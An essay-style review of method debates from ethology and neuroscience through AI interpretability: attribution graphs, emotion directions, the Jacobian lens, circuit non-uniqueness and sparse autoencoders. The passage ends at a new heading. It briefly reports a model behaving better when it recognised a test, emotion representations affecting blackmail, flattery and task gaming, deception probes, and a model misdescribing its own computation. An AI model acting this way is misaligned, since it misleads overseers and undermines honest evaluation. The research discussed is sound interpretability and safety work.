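Ten years earlier, the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen had made nearly the opposite complaint in *On aims and methods of ethology* (1963), his assessment of ethology, the biological study of behaviour, which he had helped to found. He thought psychology, in its hurry to become a respectable science, had skipped the descriptive stage that other natural sciences went through and had lost touch with the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

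His main targets were behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner, who looked for general laws of learning by rewarding rats and pigeons in small, bare boxes. Hendrie (2022), in *Back to Nature Revisited*, explains that the boxes were bare to discourage exploration and other behaviour that would get in the way. Ethologists were often field naturalists who knew of many puzzling behaviours that the textbooks did not mention. "Contempt for simple observation is a lethal trait in any science," Tinbergen wrote. But he also wanted explanations. For any behaviour, he asked what causes it, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive and how it evolved. As *What animals do not do or fail to find* notes, he thought ethology would always need both observers and experimenters.

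Skinner valued both theory and description. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 23*, he called the "mere collector of facts" the most pathetic figure in psychology. In another chapter of the same book, he complained that good researchers stopped describing behaviour too soon and tried to explain it by events inside the organism. Much of his disagreement with Tinbergen was about which behaviour deserved description, and under what conditions.

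The ethologists' first theory came from Konrad Lorenz, another founder of the field, who proposed that each behaviour has an energy that builds up until the animal performs it. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* reports that scientists have largely discarded this model, and Beer (2020), in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*, adds that Tinbergen conceded most of the criticism of his own version. Some of the observations behind the model still hold. For example, chickens kept from dust-bathing do more of it when they get the chance.

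Psychologists returned to the argument in the 2010s, after many well-known experiments failed when other researchers repeated them. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued in 2019 that the problem was too little theory. Without a general framework, they said, researchers take their hypotheses from intuition and cannot tell which results should surprise them. Bonetto, Guiller and Adam-Troian (2023), in *A Lost Idea in Psychology*, blame too little description. They cite a famous experiment in which people seemed to walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age, an effect others could not reproduce. They contrast it with Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, which he derived from watching gifted salesmen and which researchers could still replicate almost half a century later. These are well-chosen anecdotes, and Bonetto and colleagues do not count how often research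 that starts from observation replicates.

The two sides partly agree, since both object to testing isolated hypotheses. *A Causal Research Pipeline and Tutorial for Psychologists and Social Scientists* (2022) cites Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who say that such tests are not enough to develop a theory. They propose building a mathematical model and simulating it to see whether it reproduces the phenomenon before testing it on data. Somebody must first have established the phenomenon. Bonetto and colleagues, for their part, want psychologists to develop quantitative theories that evidence could refute.

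Either side could cite *Is psychological science progressing?*, which found no rise in explained variance (the share of an outcome's variation that a study's measures account for) in articles from 1956 to 2022. But this is a weak test of progress, because psychologists may have moved on to harder questions.

### Brain science on a computer chip

In brain science and psychology, nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a method works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, got around this by trying neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers fully understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Atari's game console used a nearly identical version. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and used this to build a simulation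 accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the behaviours of an animal, and simulated ten seconds of each.

Neurologists learn what a part of the brain does from what patients lose when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent to every transistor in the chip, forcing one at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for one.

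None of those 186 is a *Donkey Kong* transistor, though a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some are. Transistors carry out small, general operations, such as part of an addition, and one game may need an operation during start-up that the other two don't. With different games, the list would probably have been different. The lesion results correctly show which transistors each game needs, but they don't show that any transistor is specific to one game.

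The other methods also found patterns that look like findings about brains:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types | There is only one physical type |
| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | The examples shown do not directly control brightness |
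| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones overall, as in brains | The underlying interactions are very simple |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms like those of brain regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Several real influences | In *Pitfall* it missed an obvious influence of the accumulator on the registers, which are both small stores for numbers |
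| Summarising all activity as six patterns | Some patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | These signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

An engineering student would describe the chip as a machine that fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording could not recover that description with any of the methods, even though they had perfect data and could intervene anywhere in the chip.

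The experiment is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. Jonas and Kording say they tested a naive use of each method, and they only simulated the games starting up. A brain is also very different from a chip. But they had good reason to expect the chip to be easier, because it is smaller, has no randomness and contains only one type of part. They thought they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if their analysis had looked for hierarchical structure. Theory would have helped too, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. That only requires an idea of what kinds of parts to expect, which is much less than deriving the whole chip from general principles.

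### The worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, and its most common sex has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete diagram of the connections between these neurons, traced through thousands of electron microscope images. The diagram was very useful to experimenters. For example, Martin Chalfie and colleagues worked out how the worm backs away from a touch by combining early versions of the diagram with experiments in which they killed single neurons. But He and colleagues use the worm as an example of how such a diagram does not by itself explain behaviour.

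The diagram omits the strength of each connection and the chemical signals that travel between neurons with no direct connection, and it does not always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton measured some of what was missing by activating neurons one at a time and recording how others responded, for more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from what they had expected from the anatomy, partly because of those chemical signals. At the end of 2024 a team in China published a simulated worm that crawls towards food, but they had to fit the strengths of its connections to other data. In 2025 researchers were still combining the diagram with recordings in this way, and nobody had derived the worm's full range of behaviour from the diagram alone.

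### What carries over to artificial networks

Little of what the worm showed applies to a trained network, because the network's weights include the strength and sign of every connection. The chip is a better comparison, because Jonas and Kording also had a complete description and could predict everything the chip did, but they still had no explanation of how it worked.

However, interpretability researchers can do the experiments that Jonas and Kording wished for. They can change one word of a prompt and keep everything else the same, or make a model repeat one operation thousands of times. A researcher who thinks a component is for a particular task can remove it and test the model on hundreds of unrelated tasks. This should expose most components that only seem specific to one task, as the *Donkey Kong* transistors did. Researchers can also check their methods against a known answer by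 using Tracr, a tool released by a DeepMind team in 2023 that turns a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer.

Newell's advice about methods is also easier to follow with networks. A language model may solve the same kind of problem differently on different prompts. Averaging over prompts would hide this, but researchers can examine them one at a time. Easy experiments do not make findings fit together, though, and may even make the problem worse, since publishing a sixtieth phenomenon takes less effort than reconciling it with the other 59. Critics have also raised statistical objections to interpretability's case studies.

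Borrowing from neuroscience has had drawbacks for interpretability. Sharkey points out that neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses, perhaps as early as 1998, long before polysemantic neurons became a crisis for interpretability. He also speculates that neuroscientists concentrate on activity because the strength of a synapse is hard to measure. Interpretability researchers can easily measure a network's weights, so they have less reason to concentrate on activations.

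*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) extends Tinbergen's view to machines, arguing that nobody can fully understand them without studying their behaviour directly. His complaint about studying animals in bare boxes also applies to machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested, so researchers who observe models only in artificial tests may misjudge how the models behave elsewhere.

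Marr's objection is the hardest to answer with more experiments. He et al. apply Marr's levels to deception in AI systems. At the implementation level, researchers ask which parts of a model are involved, and at the algorithmic level, how it represents the truth and an intention to deceive. At the computational level, they have to define what counts as lying for an AI system and what purpose the lie serves. He et al. find that most work has been on implementation and that the computational level remains relatively unexplored. This matters in practice because a model can produce a false statement when it is mistaken, writing fiction or trying to mislead someone. A probe trained on false statements without distinguishing these cases might detect falsehood very accurately and still miss a model that deceives people using only true statements.

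## Case studies of how a language model computes its answers

Marr asked how the brain builds a complicated cell from simpler ones. Researchers can answer the same kind of question about an artificial network by reading its weights, as a group at OpenAI proposed in 2020. Anthropic's recent case studies of language models grew out of that proposal.

### Curve detectors and small claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compared their work to the time when biologists first saw cells through a microscope. They made three claims about neural networks:

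- Features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks (universality).

They called these claims speculative and said their evidence for universality was only anecdotal. They thought it worth stating a strong claim even if it might be false, as Theodor Schwann did in 1839 with three claims about cells. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

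Olah and colleagues took as their example a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron responds to a curved edge at a particular angle, and together they cover every angle. The researchers first studied what makes the neurons fire. When they optimised an image to excite one neuron, the image filled with curves. The photographs and artificial drawings that excited it most also contained curves, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. As they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next in the family started.

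Then the researchers read the weights. A curve detector takes its input mainly from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the strong positive weights lie along a curve. At each point on that curve, simpler detectors with a matching angle excite the neuron and those with the opposite angle inhibit it. Later neurons use the result to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their account of how it works, and the resulting detector behaved much like the original. Newell had asked psychologists for models that could carry out the task, and this was one. The account still had gaps, since the neurons might also respond to something rare, and there were many small weights that nobody could explain.

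Some neurons in image models, called high-low frequency detectors, respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. They probably help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody had predicted these neurons, though anyone might have guessed that an image model would detect curves. Their discovery is a good argument for studying networks without first listing what they should contain.

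Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled Kuhn's sciences without a paradigm, because researchers could not agree on how to judge a result. Some wanted benchmark scores, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed judging interpretability as a natural science, by whether experiments could refute its claims. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The drawback of this standard is that the claims are small. We can infer little about what the whole model will do from an account of a dozen neurons, and Olah and colleagues could only hope that researchers would eventually break down statements about behaviour into statements about circuits.

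### How an attribution graph is made

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, took this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. Most neurons in such a model are polysemantic, so tracing connections from neuron to neuron would not have told them much. They used attribution graphs instead, which are diagrams of the features that influenced one another, and the output, on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a companion paper, where they tried it on a smaller model with 18 layers. It has six steps:

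1. Train a substitute for the MLP parts of the model. The substitute has 30 million features, few of which are active at once, and researchers label each one by reading passages that activate it. (It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder.)
2. Make the substitute match the model on the chosen prompt. This means adding error terms, which make up the difference but have no interpretation, and copying the model's attention patterns without explaining them.
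3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. Prune the features and connections that made little difference.
5. Group features with related meanings by hand.
6. Suppress or activate a group in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The intervention is essential because the graph describes the substitute model, and Claude itself may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. They warn that some of the checks could not have failed. The procedure holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. They put most trust in changes to the model's final output.

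### From Dallas to Austin

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote the word "Austin". There is also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by intervening on each group:

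| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names another state's capital |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The features for naming a capital weaken, but the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

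The swap is the most convincing of these tests because damage to a model can easily produce a wrong answer but is unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers inserted. When they inserted places that are not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit this circuit less naturally.

The finished diagram is much tidier than the model. One of the "Texas" features is active mostly on text about the state's law and government, topics unrelated to the question. Another feature, late in the model, makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to answer with it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this one regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

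### Rhymes, sums and how much the graphs leave out

Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line, because it writes one token at a time. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the substitute model used to study it may lack features for some of the words.

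To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match its computation.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active on texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. To predict the year of that volume, the model has to add 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This supports the modest generalisation that the model reuses the same arithmetic in very different settings.

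They also report patterns that recurred across many graphs. Almost every prompt showed several mechanisms working in parallel. Some circuits seem to be active by default, such as one that makes the model decline to answer unless features for a familiar name suppress it. These patterns are the beginnings of a classification, but even a simple generalisation can depend on how the researchers decide which features count. When they asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 multilingual features they had grouped were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of the 27 survived pruning in all three graphs.

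Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs show what information attention heads moved from one position to another, but not why the heads attended where they did. In the French example, a crucial step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work by changing where heads attend, so it does not appear in the graph. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, though testing it takes longer.

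### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A year later, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied a family of concepts across thousands of texts. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To get one direction per emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

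The emotion directions could have been responding only to emotional vocabulary, so they were tested on other texts. In one test, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain. Changing only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, changed the activation of the emotion directions.

They then tested whether the directions affect the model's choices. They offered it every pairing of 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 emotions they tried, an emotion's earlier correlation with the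 Elo scores predicted the effect of steering well (r = 0.85).

Sofroniew and colleagues drew the general conclusion that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person with a given emotion might, because of internal representations of that emotion. They report that these representations also affect how often it blackmails people, flatters them or games its tasks. They do not claim that it feels anything. They also did not find a lasting mood, since the representations track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text.

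The study is less open-ended than the attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to avoid deciding in advance what to look for, whereas a search that starts from a list of English emotion words can find only the concepts on that list. But a fixed list puts many concepts through the same test, which leaves less room to pick only the ones that worked. The result is a catalogue of directions with a quantitative regularity, for one model. It does not explain why training would produce these directions, and Sofroniew and colleagues say the same procedure would find many concepts besides emotions.

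### The Jacobian lens and the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position. A small change to h changes the final layer at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives the size of each change. On a single prompt, it mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever it is doing at the time. They therefore averaged over positions and a thousand prompts:

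J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for positions t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they skip the remaining layers and apply J in their place:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix the model uses to score each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

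In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" topped the list in several layers. When they told it to calculate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

J-space is the set of activations formed by adding together a few of the lens's directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. If the model has picked a sport, swapping the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" makes it answer "rugby".

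Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their method, because they derived the lens from effects on words. For a fairer test, they instead obtained a direction for each concept from the model's activations when someone asks about it, and split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variance. With both parts scaled to the same strength, swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the outside part's rate fell to zero.

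Gurnee and colleagues used these and other tests to support a much broader claim than any in the 2025 paper. They argue that the J-space plays a role similar to the shared workspace in global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain runs many specialised processes outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. The model can report what is in the J-space, change it on instruction and reason with it, while routine processing goes on elsewhere. For example, the model continued a story correctly in the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the story took place. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on more complex reasoning.

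The claim also led to the prediction that if a model's silent reasoning passes through things it might say, training it in what to say when interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the original, uninterrupted situations, and removing the newly added ethical concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement. Here description produced a general claim that could be tested in a new way, though the idea came from neuroscience.

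The claim has limits. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. A transformer also lacks the feedback loops that are central to the global workspace theory of the brain. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, still found several close similarities to the human workspace. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, distinguishes the J-space from the space the model actually uses for its reasoning. The J-space only approximates that space, so the model may use a concept that the lens does not show. The main experiments used Claude models, but *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, and *Jacobian Lens* provides ready-made lenses.

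### Selected successes

Lindsey and colleagues published the cases in which their method worked, which they call a biased sample. They estimate that it worked on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this is an impression that they admit is hard to quantify. Readers therefore can't use the paper to work out how often a model plans ahead or reasons in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues also say that many findings surprised them, but they did not record their guesses beforehand.

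They reply that their examples are existence proofs. One well-tested poem is enough to refute the view that a language model never plans beyond the next word. They also tried to choose their cases before running the validation experiments, so that the results would not influence the choice. This is a good defence of claims about what a model can do, but showing what it usually does requires something like the random sample of 25 poems.

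### Several circuits for one behaviour

Selection would matter less if each successful account were the only one that fitted. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this was true for a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

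They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The problem was worse in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

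*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has a simple example of how this happens. Suppose that two components, A and B, both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is

Y = A or B

If someone removes B, the network still gives the right output, so A looks like the whole circuit. The same is true of B if someone removes A. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output is 1, and an account that mentions only B wrongly predicts 0. Only the account with both components fits all the results. Better interventions can therefore show which account is right, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones to try.

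Méloux and colleagues accept that a toy network might exaggerate the problem. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in five language models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were, ran an automatic search for circuits three times in each condition, and got 75 circuits.

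Makou and colleagues found different-looking circuits for rare and common tokens, but comparing the diagrams was a misleading way to judge whether the models had separate mechanisms. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches in the same condition produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

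Many of the competing circuits found in a real model may be different partial descriptions of one mechanism, and researchers can keep the connections that most searches find. Circuit scores can also be misleading. A common test keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search had excluded, and this raised the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

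Researchers also choose what form an explanation takes. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time, as machines that move between a few states. These descriptions did not refer to circuits.

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss themselves, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" can ignore other circuits that might fit. Attribution graphs also avoid the simplest version of the mistake, because the method doesn't search for the smallest sufficient circuit and can show parallel paths, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The reply is much weaker when someone wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism, because a circuit that nobody has identified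 could produce the same behavior.

### Findings in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanisms.

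In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from trained and randomised Pythia models. A second language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. But these standard scores missed a difference in the features themselves. In the random networks, most features responded to one token or a few at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

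*The Dead Salmons* proposes to repeat each analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

Twenty copies are enough to bring p just below 0.05 if none of them matches the real network. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with mixed results. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

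The third probe predicted latitude and longitude. In a small Pythia model, the initial token embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers raised it slightly. The finding still holds because the trained layers clearly outperformed the random ones, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

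Random networks are a weaker objection to case studies that end in a specific change of output. A network with random weights does not answer "Austin", so nobody could change its answer to "Sacramento". Interventions don't fully answer the objection, because other researchers have matched algorithms to the internal states of random networks when they allowed a flexible enough search. Lindsey and colleagues reduced that risk by fixing their groups of features first. *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses without testing them. That exemption would cover drawing an attribution graph, but not the claim that Claude actually gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas.

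## Sparse autoencoders, a catalogue built on a hypothesis

Anthropic's researchers built their attribution graphs from learned features because they thought the model's own neurons were too tangled to use. The superposition hypothesis explained why the neurons were tangled and suggested sparse autoencoders as a remedy. Researchers used them to build the largest catalogues in interpretability, some with tens of millions of entries. In 2026 several groups went back to the neurons and found them much easier to interpret than most people had expected.

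### Storing three features in two neurons

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. A commenter on that post suggests another, that a neuron may seem polysemantic because the researcher has no word for the single thing it represents. For example, someone who had never heard of entropy might find that a neuron measuring it responds both to warmth and to two gases mixing, and so call the neuron polysemantic.

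A small example shows how features could share neurons. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and the network needs three features, for French, computer code and poetry. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

code = (−0.5, 0.87)

poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network projects the activation onto that feature's direction and sets any negative result to zero. For French prose, the activation is (1, 0) and the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network detects only the French feature. For a programming tutorial in French, the activation is the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network detects the right two features, but at half strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0).

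The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. It also makes the neurons look polysemantic. The second neuron, for example, is positive for code and negative for poetry, and nothing about code or poetry explains why they share a neuron.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. A network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions that interfere with each other much less. The toy models showed that superposition can happen,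 but not that it explained the neurons in real models. Most researchers went on to build tools that assumed it did.

### Learning the dictionary

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, considered three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, extract the features from a model that does, or combine the two. They chose to extract the features by dictionary learning. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used the same idea in 1996 to explain the edge detectors in the visual cortex.

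A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation x as a sum of dictionary directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the approximation, b is a constant, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. A small network calculates the strengths from x. Training adjusts that network and the directions together to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

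The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how heavily. Ideally the penalty would count the active features, but a count changes in jumps and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly, so the penalty uses their total strength instead.

This substitution has a side effect called shrinkage. If one feature is present at strength 1, the best f minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder outputs 0.9 instead of 1. Several groups published fixes in 2024.

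The penalty also affects which features the autoencoder finds. The autoencoder can write the French programming tutorial's activation, (0.5, 0.87), as French plus code, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has room for a separate entry that points in exactly that direction, the autoencoder can write the same activation at a penalty of only λ. Whether "French programming tutorial" becomes a feature therefore depends on how common such pages are and how large a dictionary the researcher chose.

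Bricken, Templeton and colleagues started with a one-layer model with 512 neurons. A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. About two thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left millions that were. When the researchers held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

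They also checked whether they could have found the same features by looking at individual neurons. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They then inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features by hand. The neurons were noticeably harder to interpret and were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

### Errors, unstable entries and a failed test

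The reconstruction error persisted, and Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, tried to estimate how much it matters. When the autoencoder's approximation replaces the activations at one layer, the model predicts text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Reporting the increase in error on an ordinary scale obscured this in papers. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most computation. Neel Nanda agreed with the main point but replied that it is hard to convert the error into computation accurately.

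The entries also changed with the size of the dictionary. Small dictionaries lacked some features, while in larger ones a single feature split into several narrower ones and some entries turned out to be combinations of others, as the sparsity penalty would suggest. Researchers also found a problem they call feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words that begin with L and another for "lion". On the word "lion", the penalty is lower if only the "lion" entry is active and the L direction is folded into it. The first entry is then inactive on a word that begins with L, so its label is wrong in a way that few people would notice. Someone who trains an autoencoder also decides in advance how many features there can be, much as the quinarians fixed the number of groups at five.

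Training the same dictionary twice from different random starts tests how many of its entries come from the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran this test on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In a dictionary of 32,000 entries, about 9,800 had a close match in the second dictionary. In a dictionary of a million, only about 22,000 did, so most of its entries depended on the random start. The matched entries were active more often than the rest, but made up only 14% of the activity in the largest dictionary.

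This would have mattered little to a safety team if the features had been useful. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the features helped detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe detected them almost perfectly. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar kinds, where researchers had hoped cleaner concepts would generalise better. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise found no advantage over standard classifiers across 113 tasks. The DeepMind team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority and later changed its whole strategy, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

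These tests all started with a concept that somebody had already named and collected examples of, which favors a probe because it is trained on exactly that concept. A dictionary is more useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for, since it can show which entries are active on a puzzling prompt. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an entry that was active on code with a hidden backdoor was also active on pictures of devices with hidden cameras. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature served both for sums and for the dates of journal volumes, and probably nobody would have thought to train a probe for it. An entry found this way still needs testing, but it can be a good lead even if it isn't a basic unit of the network.

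### Sharkey's crisis

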